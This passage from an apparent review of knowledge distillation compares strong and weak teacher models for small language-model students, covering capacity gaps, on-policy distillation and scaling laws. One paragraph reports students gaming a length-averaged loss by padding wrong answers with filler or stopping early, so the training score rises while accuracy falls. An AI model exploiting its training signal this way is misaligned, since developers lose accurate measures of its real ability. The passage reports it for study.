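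Luck can easily produce a result like the small teacher's wins on eight of 11 tasks, which seem to favor the capacity view. The small teacher's lead with the 0.5-billion student ranged from 2 to 26 points on those tasks, and 2 points is two test questions. Even the 26-point lead is doubtful. It came from a task with three swapped objects, where the student scored 95% with the small teacher and 69% with the large one. The group later trained both students again, using only problems that both teachers had solved, and the scores were 85% and 83%. The small teacher's training set for this task was the same both times, so its student's 10-point drop must be variation between runs.

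Averages over all 15 tasks are steadier. Across the four students, average accuracy was 67.49% with the small teacher and 67.95% with the large one, effectively a tie. But the result depends on the student. The table shows the averages by student size, with and without Dyck Languages, a task that requires supplying missing closing brackets.

| Student | Small teacher | Large teacher | Small teacher, without Dyck | Large teacher, without Dyck |
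|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.7 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 3 billion | 74.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 billion | 78.4 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The smallest student scored 4.4 points higher with the small teacher than with the large one. The choice of test questions alone would give that difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, and variation between runs adds to it. But the small teacher also led by 4.3 points in the second set of runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Without Dyck Languages, the middle two students do equally well with either teacher, and the 7-billion-parameter student does slightly better with the large one. This is roughly what the capacity view predicts, though the gap seems to matter only below about a billion parameters.

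The 0.5-billion-parameter student had solved about 32% of the three-object problems before training, so even its 69% with the large teacher was a big improvement. A developer who picked the wrong teacher would still have kept most of the benefit of training.

### What the test leaves open

The group repeated four tasks with three random seeds each and found no capacity-gap pattern that held across seeds. They chose tasks that had shown no such pattern or on which training had hardly helped, because those findings seemed most in need of checking. They did not repeat any of the eight tasks that had shown the pattern, so nobody knows how many of those eight results would hold across seeds.

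A defender of the capacity view could also object that both teachers were large. The 14-billion-parameter teacher is 28 times the size of the smallest student, whose best teacher would have a little over 1 billion parameters under Zhang and colleagues' rule of thumb. The test included no teacher of that size. Such a teacher would have been useless on some tasks, since even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant solves only 3.6% of the Dyck problems. But it would have been worth testing on the three-object task, where the 3-billion-parameter assistant solves 67.6% of the problems.

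The two-out-of-10 result for trace length is weaker evidence than it appears, because the long traces were not very long. When the group let students write up to 4,000 tokens, the 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 449 tokens after learning from QwQ and 299 after learning from the ordinary assistant. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, training on long traces lengthened a 7-billion-parameter student's answers to simple arithmetic from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The BIG-Bench Hard result therefore shows that small students can cope with somewhat longer answers, but it hardly tests whether they can cope with the thousands of tokens of checking and backtracking that caused trouble in mathematics.

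### More correct answers

The large teacher's clearest success was on Dyck Languages, where it solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the small teacher solved 49. Its students scored 18.50 points higher on average across the four student sizes. When both teachers supplied solutions to the same 44 problems, the difference fell to 3.25 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 49% with the large teacher's full data and 14% with the small teacher's. When trained on only the shared problems, it scored 12% with either teacher.

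The 18.50 figure is probably too high. The 3-billion-parameter student's 30-point difference shrank to 8 points when the group averaged results over three seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's difference is solid, at 49.7% against 13.0% with only about 2 points of variation between seeds.

The comparison of QwQ with the ordinary 32-billion assistant supports the same conclusion. On Dyck Languages, the ordinary assistant solved 88 problems to QwQ's 61, and its students led by an average of 15.50 points. That lead fell to 5.75 points on shared problems. On alphabetical sorting, QwQ solved more problems and its students led by an average of 11.50 points, which fell to 4.75 on shared problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that a strong teacher's advantage comes mostly from how many correct answers it gives, and much less from how well it explains them.

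The filter equalized the number of examples, but it also removed the problems that only the strong teacher could solve, presumably the hardest ones. And because every student went through its data twice, a student with 90 examples received 84% more updates than one with 49. The group had found the same confound between data and number of updates in Mix Distillation. To separate the two, one could train one student on all 90 of the large teacher's solutions for as many updates as the small teacher's student received, and another on a random 49 of them.

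Across all 15 tasks, filtering cut the large teacher's data by 12.7% and the small teacher's by 4.8%. Once both had to teach the same problems, the average was 64.34% for the large teacher and 65.70% for the small one. That 1.4-point lead is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that the stronger teacher explained things better. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports a similar result from a much larger comparison, with 30 teachers and six student models. Even among correct answers, the strongest teacher's were not always the best for a given student, and choosing answers to suit the student worked better than choosing them by the teacher's strength.

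### Can a weak teacher supply as much?

If quantity is what counts, a developer can also get it by asking a cheaper teacher more often. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared teachers at equal computing cost. Producing a token takes computation roughly in proportion to a model's size, so if $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ the number of attempts at each problem,

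$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}} \times S_{\text{strong}}$$

When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model made three attempts at each competition problem in the MATH training set and the 27-billion model made one, the smaller model solved 11% more of the problems. A 7-billion student trained on the smaller model's solutions scored 6% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the larger model's. With 30 attempts against 10, the student's gain was 5.8%.

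By the same formula, the 14-billion teacher could have made five attempts on Dyck Languages for every one by the 72-billion teacher. The smaller teacher had failed on 101 of the 150 problems, so it had many to retry. The test by Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore supports using the strong teacher when a developer collects one answer per problem, or when time and money for generating data are not a concern. It doesn't show that the strong teacher is the cheapest source of correct answers.

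Extra attempts help mainly when they solve new problems. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compared training on one correct solution to each of 8,739 mathematics problems with training on all 57,380 correct solutions to them. For four of five small students, scores differed by no more than 1.3 points between the two sets, but a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 18.0% with the smaller set and 23.2% with the larger one.

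Repeated attempts also let in more bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found that the weaker teacher's correct answers on MATH rested on faulty reasoning 7 percentage points more often than the stronger teacher's. The problem would be far worse on a yes-or-no task, where a teacher that guesses five times gets at least one right answer 97% of the time. A developer can't make a weak teacher equal to a strong one on such tasks just by sampling more.

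Faulty solutions can still be useful, though. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces ending in a wrong answer improved students' reasoning, sometimes more than correct solutions written by people. If that also holds for weak teachers, discarding every wrong answer makes a weak teacher look worse than it is. However, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a less successful teacher that produced more training steps than a better one because its failed attempts at using websites ran longer, and there the quality of the data appeared to matter more than the quantity.

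Which teacher is better may depend on the amount of training data. In *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026), larger teachers did better with large training sets and lost their advantage as the sets shrank. By that standard, 150 problems per task is very little, and a bigger set might have favored the 72-billion-parameter teacher more. But the students in that study learned from the teachers' probabilities. The study's explanation is that a small teacher assigns more informative probabilities to the answers it doesn't choose, which may not apply to students that learn from text.

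### Two guidelines, and where they apply

Kajitsuka and colleagues end with two pieces of advice. The first is to check that training improves the student at all before comparing teachers. The 30-point rule can forecast this from a few worked examples, without any training, but it is approximate. On an object-counting task just below the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher. On an arithmetic task with almost the same gap, the 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 27% to 58% with the small teacher and 89% with the large one.

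The second guideline is to choose the better-performing teacher, but it applies only if training helps and the candidates differ substantially in performance. The group suggests that the difference becomes decisive when one teacher supplies about 1.3 times as many correct examples as the other. That threshold comes from two tasks, Dyck Languages and alphabetical sorting, and most of the results behind the advice are single runs with about 100 test questions per task.

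In some realistic projects, however, a stronger teacher still produced a weaker student. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ than from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 while building a dataset for actual use. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) covers training for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, and found that the strongest candidate, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the worst teacher. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, its student scored about 5 points below GLM 4.7's student, which reached only 8.6%. Checking a few hundred examples from each teacher is still wise, even when one teacher is clearly stronger.

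Most of the support for the second guideline doesn't apply to chat assistants. Kajitsuka and colleagues didn't test instruction following, and their main explanation depends on a program that can discard wrong answers. No program can check advice or a polite email against a correct answer, so a developer normally keeps whatever the teacher writes. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, every teacher answered the same instructions, so none supplied more data than another. A strong teacher would regain some of its advantage if the developer discarded answers that a reward model scored poorly, since more of its answers would pass.

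Ranking teachers is also harder when an assistant has several jobs. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with 0.6 billion parameters that learned to summarize and label articles from one of three teachers: an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter assistant, and a third teacher that differed from the others in both scale and data. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries than the third teacher's student, scoring 75.1 against 71.0, but the third teacher's student was the best at labeling, with 66.3 against 57.8 for the next best. On the 22 shortest articles, the ordinary assistant's students stayed faithful to the text 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the reasoning model's students and 36% for the third teacher's. The sample of 22 articles is small, and the third teacher's results may not reflect scale alone,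 but a single ranking of these teachers would have hidden differences that users would care about.

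## Whether training on the student's own attempts removes the gap

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes every answer and the teacher only scores the tokens, doesn't always remove the gap. In several of its failures, the stronger teacher again produces the worse student. Nearly all the students so far learned from text they hadn't written. If strong teachers sometimes fail because small students can't copy text they would never write, training on the student's own answers should solve the problem, and a stronger teacher should give better scores.

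### One update, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to get a bloodstain out of a shirt, and a small assistant has so far written "Soak it in". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three words can come next.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | $d$, log of teacher ÷ student | Push | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 | +0.64 | 0.45 |
| hot | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.80 | 0.44 |
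| soapy | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 | +0.16 | 0.12 |

Let $\bar d$ be the average of $d$, weighted by the student's probabilities. Here it is −1.16. On average, an update changes the student's raw score for a word $v$ in proportion to

$$\text{push}(v) = p_S(v)\,\big[d(v) - \bar d\,\big]$$

The teacher assigns "cold" a higher probability than the student does, so the update raises the student's probability for "cold" and lowers it for "hot". With a step size of 0.5, one update makes "cold" the student's most probable word.

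Because of the factor $p_S(v)$, the push on a word is small when the student gives that word a low probability. If the teacher gave a word probability 0.5 and the student gave it 0.001, the push would be less than 0.01. In supervised fine-tuning on an answer containing the same word, it would be 0.999. On-policy distillation therefore avoids the large corrections that come with unfamiliar text, but it can hardly teach a word that the student never uses. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* and conclude that in any one step a teacher can do little more than strengthen continuations the student already considers.

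### Similar enough to follow, different enough to help

The overlap ratio of Li and colleagues measures how many of the student's likely tokens are also likely for the teacher. Let $A_t$ be the student's $k$ most probable tokens at position $t$ of its own answer, and $B_t$ the teacher's. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|A_t \cap B_t|}{k}$$

The group mostly used $k = 16$, so two lists with 12 tokens in common give that position an overlap of 0.75.

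The group tried two 4-billion-parameter teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and the one with more initial overlap produced the better student. However, the group had trained that teacher by reinforcement learning on the same 17,000 mathematics problems that it then used for distillation. In a separate experiment, the same teacher taught better with those problems than with an equal number of others, even though the overlap was lower. The teacher's familiarity with the problems may therefore explain part of the first result, and more overlap doesn't always mean better teaching.

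A student can also learn nothing from a teacher it overlaps with heavily. DeepSeek has released 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same reasoning traces. When the group distilled the larger into the smaller, the student didn't improve. The group then used a different teacher, JustRL, which is a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. JustRL scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the student it taught closed more than 80% of the gap between its own starting score and JustRL's.

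JustRL was also the student in the group's reverse experiment. Training it towards either its own 1.5-billion starting model or the 7-billion model lowered its score to about where it had been before reinforcement learning. A student doesn't necessarily move towards its teacher's score, because the loss uses only token probabilities, not scores or right answers. On the student's text, the 7-billion model's probabilities were evidently close to those of the starting model, so training towards either one undid the changes that reinforcement learning had made.

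Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher must have reasoning patterns similar to the student's and knowledge that the student hasn't already encountered in training. More reinforcement learning is one way to give the teacher that knowledge. Teachers with this extra training did better than those without it in both model families the group tested.

These conditions are in tension, since a teacher with something new to offer must differ from the student somewhere. They are also hard to apply in advance. A lack of new knowledge explains why the 7-billion-parameter model failed, but nobody could have measured that lack before training.

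### What is the new knowledge?

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten teacher-student pairs. The table shows how many points each student gained, averaged over six mathematics competitions.

| Teacher of a 1.5-billion DeepSeek student | Gain | Teacher of a 1.7-billion Qwen3 student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion | +11.0 | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning in mathematics | +15.3 |
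| JustRL, 1.5 billion | +8.1 | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning in programming | +8.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.5 | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning in mathematics | +5.1 |
| Light-R1, 7 billion | +0.7 | Qwen3-8B | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 7 billion | +0.2 | Qwen3-4B | +0.5 |

The two best teachers for the DeepSeek student were no larger than the student. Across all ten pairs, the teacher's own score had almost no correlation with the student's gain (−0.01). A developer choosing by size or by score would have lost 7 to 11 points on the DeepSeek student. Choosing by score would have worked for the Qwen3 student, however.

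The group tested whether a better teacher helps because it knows the answers to more of the training problems. They made one set of 7,000 problems that two teachers had both solved and another that both had failed. JustRL raised the DeepSeek student by 4.4 points with the solved problems and by 6.1 with the failed ones, while the 7-billion model gave no improvement with either. The teachers had only one attempt at each problem, so they might have solved some of the "failed" ones on another try, but their ability to solve the problems clearly didn't decide whether the student improved.

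In Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, the strong teacher's main advantage was its larger supply of correct solutions. That advantage disappears in on-policy training because the teacher doesn't supply solutions.

Yang and colleagues propose that students learn where to be uncertain. At some positions a model finds several next tokens plausible, and at others it is nearly certain. The group measured this uncertainty at every position for the student and the teacher, then correlated the two. A low correlation before training predicted a large gain, and the correlations ranked all five teachers correctly for each student. The group also built an artificial teacher that kept the DeepSeek student's own ranking of tokens but had JustRL's level of certainty at each position. After 100 training steps, it had raised the student's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for JustRL itself. Almost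 half the benefit may therefore come from changing how certain the student is, rather than from new knowledge.

The predictor needs a test on new pairs, because the group first observed the pattern in four of these ten. It also appears to contradict Li and colleagues' first condition. Yang and colleagues count low overlap as a good sign, and in their data it had a weak positive relationship with the students' gains (0.49, with an interval that includes zero). But their ten teachers are all closely related to the students, so perhaps none was different enough to be hard to follow, and more disagreement could simply mean that the student had more to learn.

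### Supervised fine-tuning first

When the teacher is too different from the student, Li and colleagues recommend ordinary fine-tuning before on-policy distillation. They collected 200,000 solutions from the ordinary Qwen3-4B assistant, discarded unfinished and repetitive ones, and fine-tuned the 1.7-billion base model on the rest. They then ran on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other problems. This student started with much more overlap with the teacher, trained more smoothly and finished well ahead of one trained only with on-policy distillation.

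The comparison favors the remedy, because the first student also had up to 200,000 extra training examples. A third student with only the fine-tuning would show how much the on-policy phase added. The remedy also begins by making the student copy the teacher's text, which is the problem on-policy distillation was supposed to avoid. A 1.7-billion-parameter student coped with that here, but the test didn't include the smallest students, which had the most trouble with copied reasoning in earlier experiments.

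### Teachers also meet unfamiliar text

When the student writes the training text, the teacher has to judge sentences it would never write itself. Li and colleagues cut off long attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter student at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were right 37 percentage points more often than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more often after 16,000. By then, the teacher could rarely correct a failing attempt, and its scores for the student's text were probably not much use either.

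The same weakness appeared in training, where limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per answer produced the best students. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, overlap collapsed late in training, first at the ends of answers and then closer to the start. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports that a teacher's feedback on later parts of an answer often fails to distinguish between the student's options, and that students did better when training stopped using the feedback once this happened. Most chat answers are only a few hundred tokens long, so they should largely avoid this problem.

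### The strongest of four teachers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct failure in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. Their student was again the Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The four teachers were the ordinary Qwen3 assistants with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, without written reasoning, and a version of each after reinforcement learning. The strongest teacher, the 4-billion model after reinforcement learning, averaged 65.4% on seven mathematics tests, against 50.2% for its 1.7-billion counterpart.

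According to the group's training curves, students of the two ordinary teachers improved quickly but soon plateaued. The student of the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning improved slowly at first but ended up the best. The student of the strongest teacher stayed near 2% on AIME 2025.

The group's explanation is that the strongest teacher's scores pointed the wrong way. For each attempt, let $\overline{\Delta}$ be the average over its tokens of $\log p_T - \log p_S$. Informativeness is the difference between right and wrong attempts:

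$$\mathcal{I} = \text{mean}\big(\overline{\Delta}\mid\text{right}\big) - \text{mean}\big(\overline{\Delta}\mid\text{wrong}\big)$$

Here is an invented example with four attempts by one student and two possible teachers:

| Attempt | Teacher A's $\overline{\Delta}$ | Teacher B's $\overline{\Delta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Right | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.50 | −0.40 |

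For teacher A, $\mathcal{I} = -0.15 - (-0.40) = +0.25$, so training discourages the wrong attempts more than the right ones. For teacher B, $\mathcal{I} = -0.70 - (-0.35) = -0.35$, so training does the opposite. B could be very good at mathematics and still have this effect, for example if the student's right answers are abrupt and its wrong ones look like B's own tidy solutions.

In the experiment, informativeness stayed negative for the strongest teacher and close to zero for the ordinary ones. For the best teacher, it began negative and rose above zero as the student improved. Informativeness is therefore a poor way to choose a teacher in advance, since choosing by the starting values would have meant picking an ordinary model. The student's progress may also have caused part of the rise, rather than resulting from it.

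Li and colleagues' data provide a counterexample. They calculated the same per-token average for their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, which had taught the 1.5-billion-parameter student nothing. Given one right and one wrong attempt, that teacher scored the right one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL, which had taught the student well. Evidently, a teacher can score right answers higher and still fail to improve the student. Li and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek teacher's token-level corrections mostly canceled each other out, but they didn't test this.

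### How bad was the failure?

Wang and colleagues' final results are much kinder to the strongest teacher than their curves. They tried ordinary on-policy distillation and two ways of taming extreme token scores. Clipping cuts every score off at a fixed limit. Compression replaces a score $x$ with $\text{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$, so −6 becomes about −1.9. These are the students' averages on the seven tests:

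| Treatment of token scores | 1.7-billion teacher | 4-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Clipping | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| Compression | 30.4 | 26.8 |

The student averaged 4.5 before training, and reinforcement learning without a teacher raised it to 22.4. By these figures, the 4-billion model was a useful teacher, though not the best one. With clipping, its student scored 13.5% on AIME 2025. The curves that show the student staying near 2% also come from runs with clipping, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that the smaller teacher did slightly better, by an amount that depends on how the scores are treated.

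The group also tried a student that was already an assistant, the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B. With clipping, the 4-billion-parameter teacher now did better on three of four competitions, with an average of 34.4 against 33.4. Almost all of the one-point lead comes from AIME 2025, though the group calls the result a decisive win.

Some of the trouble came less from the choice of teacher than from the loss, which averages over tokens and so lets a student improve its average by changing the length of an answer. Suppose a wrong answer of 400 tokens has a total score of −40, or −0.10 per token. If the student adds 1,600 tokens of filler that the teacher scores at zero, the average improves to −0.02 and the answer is still wrong. In one run the answers grew until they hit the length limit, and in another the student learned to write a safe opening and stop. Accuracy fell both times while the training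 score went up. A developer of a chat assistant should watch for both rambling and stopping early, which are hard to catch without a program that checks the final answer.

### Why did one 4-billion teacher succeed and another fail?

Both groups gave the same 1.7-billion base model a 4-billion Qwen3 teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning. For Li and colleagues it was the better of two teachers, and for Wang and colleagues it was the worst of four. But the two experiments differ in nearly everything else:

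| | The successful teacher | The unsuccessful teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | Base model | Finished assistant |
| Problems used for distillation | DAPO-Math, which had also trained the teacher | Nemotron-Cascade mathematics |
| Prompt | Instructions to solve step by step | A marker before each answer that turns reasoning mode off |
| Tokens scored at each position | The student's 16 most probable | Only the one it wrote |
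| Extreme scores | No clipping reported | Clipped |
| Longest answer in training | 7,168 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Clipping is an unlikely cause, because it improved the 4-billion-parameter teacher's results in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Scoring one token instead of 16 is also unlikely, since Li and colleagues tried both and found little difference in accuracy. The longer answers may have contributed, because Li and colleagues' runs went badly above 10,000 tokens. The prompts may matter as well. With another teacher, the student recovered about 80% of the gap, which rose to 85% when the prompts used the wording from that teacher's training.

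The teacher's training history seems the most promising explanation. The successful teacher went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, so it probably still wrote much like the base student. The unsuccessful one had gone through all of Alibaba's assistant training first. When Wang and colleagues switched to a student with similar assistant training, the same teacher worked at least as well as the smaller teacher. The largest gain in Yang and colleagues' experiments, 15.3 points, also came from pairing an assistant with a reinforcement-trained assistant.

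None of this proves the point, because no group changed one factor at a time. A good test would use both 4-billion-parameter teachers on both the base student and the assistant student, with identical prompts and loss. For now, the two papers don't contradict each other, and they show that a label such as "4 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning" isn't enough to predict how well a model will work as a teacher.

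### A limit that remains

Even a good on-policy teacher may not give a small student abilities it lacked. Wang and colleagues let their students attempt each problem up to 1,024 times. The distilled students did clearly better than the base model without distillation at up to about 64 attempts, but the base model caught up with more attempts. Distillation had mainly made the students much more likely to find, on the first try, solutions they could already reach.

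*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds the same in 27 combinations of training route, student size and test. In every one, the distilled student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems that the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. This is a demanding comparison, so the result doesn't prove there is a fixed ceiling, but it is consistent with the update formula, which barely changes the probability of rare continuations. The smallest students also had trouble finishing their answers. In reasoning mode, the answers they completed were right more often after distillation, but they completed too few.

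The capacity view remains reasonable. On-policy distillation removes the need to copy difficult text, but the student's own abilities may still limit how much it gains.

### Choosing a teacher for each token

Compatibility-Adjusted Reward gives each teacher one score for a whole dataset. With on-policy training, a developer can change teachers in the middle of a sentence, since a teacher only has to score the next token. Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, do this by giving teacher $i$ a score $S_i$ at each position and turning the scores into weights:

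$$w_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

The student then learns from the weighted mixture of teachers. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring teacher. The group tried two scores. One favors the more confident teacher, and the other favors the teacher whose predictions or internal features are closest to the student's.

In one experiment, a 4-billion Qwen3 student learned to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. One teacher was an 8-billion kernel specialist and the other a 30-billion general reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of 100 tasks that the student solved:

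| Teacher | First attempt | At least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 9.6 | 53 |
| Kernel specialist only | 4.5 | 49 |
| Reasoning model only | 6.1 | 42 |
| More confident teacher at each token | 22.4 | 82 |
| More similar teacher at each token | 14.3 | 69 |

Either teacher alone made the student worse, but using both and letting the more confident one teach each token more than doubled the student's first-attempt score. In a task that combined a mathematics problem with a kernel, choosing the teacher by similarity worked best, with 29.3% success within 16 attempts, compared with 20.1% for the better single teacher. In ordinary programming the choice hardly mattered, and a single programming teacher had the best first-attempt score on one of the two tests.

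The group tried several values of $\tau$ and versions of the loss, so its best results are probably a little better than a developer should expect. Its explanation of when to use each score is also shaky. It argues that the similarity score works when the teachers are closely related to the student and the confidence score works when they aren't, but it treats the same kernel specialist as closely related in one experiment and not in the other.

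*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger teacher and the student the same hint about the problem, then switches between them as the source of the training signal. It follows the teacher more closely where the two still disagree strongly. The method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 7.5 points on average over eight benchmarks for language models. Dropping the 20% of tokens with the largest disagreement cut the early gain by about half, while dropping a random 20% made almost no difference.

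### What developers do, and the evidence outside mathematics

On-policy distillation is now common at large AI companies. Armandpour and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose training includes it. Qwen3 is the clearest example for small assistants. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names two possible teachers, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, for students as small as 0.6 billion. Its description of the method doesn't compare teachers, so it shows that these large ones were good enough, but not that a smaller one would have been worse.

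*Ministral 3* (2026) reports that in pre-training, Mistral's small models learned better from the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, they benefited from the stronger Mistral Medium 3.1. The best teacher may therefore depend on the stage of training, but this comparison isn't specific to on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng point out that the formulas for predicting when a teacher is too strong come from pre-training on existing text, so they don't help here either.

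Nearly all the controlled tests of on-policy teachers are in mathematics, mostly with students of 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters. The few results from other areas are informative but limited. Armandpour and colleagues used yes-or-no reading questions and a multiple-choice knowledge test, but didn't train any students. They estimated which next tokens would most improve a student's chance of a right answer, then measured how well a teacher's guidance agreed with that estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1.

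On the reading questions, teachers of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.018, 0.018 and 0.016 for a 0.6-billion student. The student itself, with a correct solution in its prompt, scored 0.047. The same three larger teachers scored higher for a 1.7-billion student, at 0.040, 0.053 and 0.036. The researchers think the smallest student can't interpret signals from a much larger model. If so, the 4-billion teacher should have suited it better than the 14-billion one, but their scores were nearly the same. Most of these differences are also within the scores' uncertainty.

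*Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) used one 12-billion-parameter teacher for two students. The 4-billion student roughly matched a conventionally trained model of its size, and the 1-billion student fell slightly short, at 85.2 against 85.9 on a translation quality score. The shortfall may reflect a capacity limit, but without a second teacher for comparison, the results can't show whether a smaller teacher would have helped.

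The result closest to assistant behavior comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which describes on-policy distillation from teachers trained to prefer bears. Students picked up the preference from teachers of other sizes and model families, often more strongly than from a teacher built on their own base model. Neither the strength of the teacher's preference nor the size ratio between teacher and student explained the differences in transfer. One model with 160 million parameters passed the preference on to every larger model in its family but picked up little of it from any of them.

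## Whether longer training changes which teacher is best

A small student may do badly with a strong teacher because it has too few parameters to learn from that teacher or because it has not trained for long enough. If it has too few parameters, a weaker teacher should produce a better student however long training lasts. The stronger teacher should eventually produce the better student if the problem is too little training.

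Researchers have tested this mainly in pre-training, before a model becomes an assistant. The student reads ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Researchers then measure how well the student predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions, which gives little direct evidence about helpfulness or refusals.

### A formula for the student's loss

For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, and some were larger than their teachers. The group measured each student's loss on real text it hadn't seen, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

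$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. Everything after the plus sign is imitation error, the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters ($N_S$) or more training tokens ($D_S$), and the two factors before it depend on the teacher's strength. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens. The other letters, including $d_1$, are fitted constants. When $L_T$ is well above $d_1$ times $\tilde L_S$, the teacher is weak for this student and the imitation error is small, but the error grows as the teacher improves. The formula's predictions are accurate to within about 1%.

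A better teacher helps only while the teacher's loss $L_T$ falls by more than the imitation error rises, as in Zhang and colleagues' error decomposition. Longer training makes imitation easier by shrinking the fraction with $D_S$ and lowering $\tilde L_S$. But it can't change the fraction with $N_S$, which depends only on the student's size.

Here is an invented example with three teachers. In the third column, longer training halves the imitation error. In the fourth, the student's size is the main obstacle, so longer training removes only a tenth of the error.

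| Teacher's loss | Student's loss, short run | Long run, error halved | Long run, error cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| 2.40 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.43 | 2.61 |

The middle teacher is best when training is short. The strongest teacher overtakes it if longer training halves the error, but not if most of the error remains because of the student's size.

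The fitted formula is closer to the last column. For a student of fixed size, the best teacher gets only slightly stronger as training grows from 250 billion to 16 trillion tokens, whereas a larger student benefits from a clearly stronger teacher. The formula predicts that too strong a teacher would produce a worse student even with unlimited data. Song and Zheng cite the study as showing that a bigger training budget changes which teacher is best, which is right about the direction, but the change is small.

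These predictions go far beyond the data, since 16 trillion tokens is about 31 times the length of the longest run. The formula may also be wrong for extremely strong teachers. If a teacher's probabilities matched real text exactly, learning from them would amount to ordinary pre-training with less noise. With unlimited data, such a teacher should produce the best possible student of a given size.

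### Learning ability and size

Busbridge and colleagues argue that the capacity gap is a difference in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. In their experiments, a teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were equally useful if they predicted text equally well. A rule based on parameter counts, such as the linear "law of capacity gap", can therefore hold only for some teachers. In a toy task, they also trained one large teacher on increasing amounts of data. The student improved at first, then got worse, although neither network had changed size.

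They also prove, in a much simpler mathematical model, that a capacity gap can persist with unlimited data. Suppose the correct answer is a sum of three parts, each with a weight of 3, and the student can represent only the first part. A teacher with the same limitation learns the correct weight of 3, and the student copies it. Now suppose a larger teacher can represent all three parts, but the size of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) can't exceed 4. The correct weights have a size of about 5.2, so the teacher has to shrink each one to about 2.3. This teacher is much more accurate than the first, but the student copies a weight of about 2.3 instead of 3.

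In this model, the teacher harms the student when learning things the student can't learn makes the teacher worse at something the student could have learned. It isn't clear how often that happens in language models, where a larger teacher is usually better at easy predictions too.

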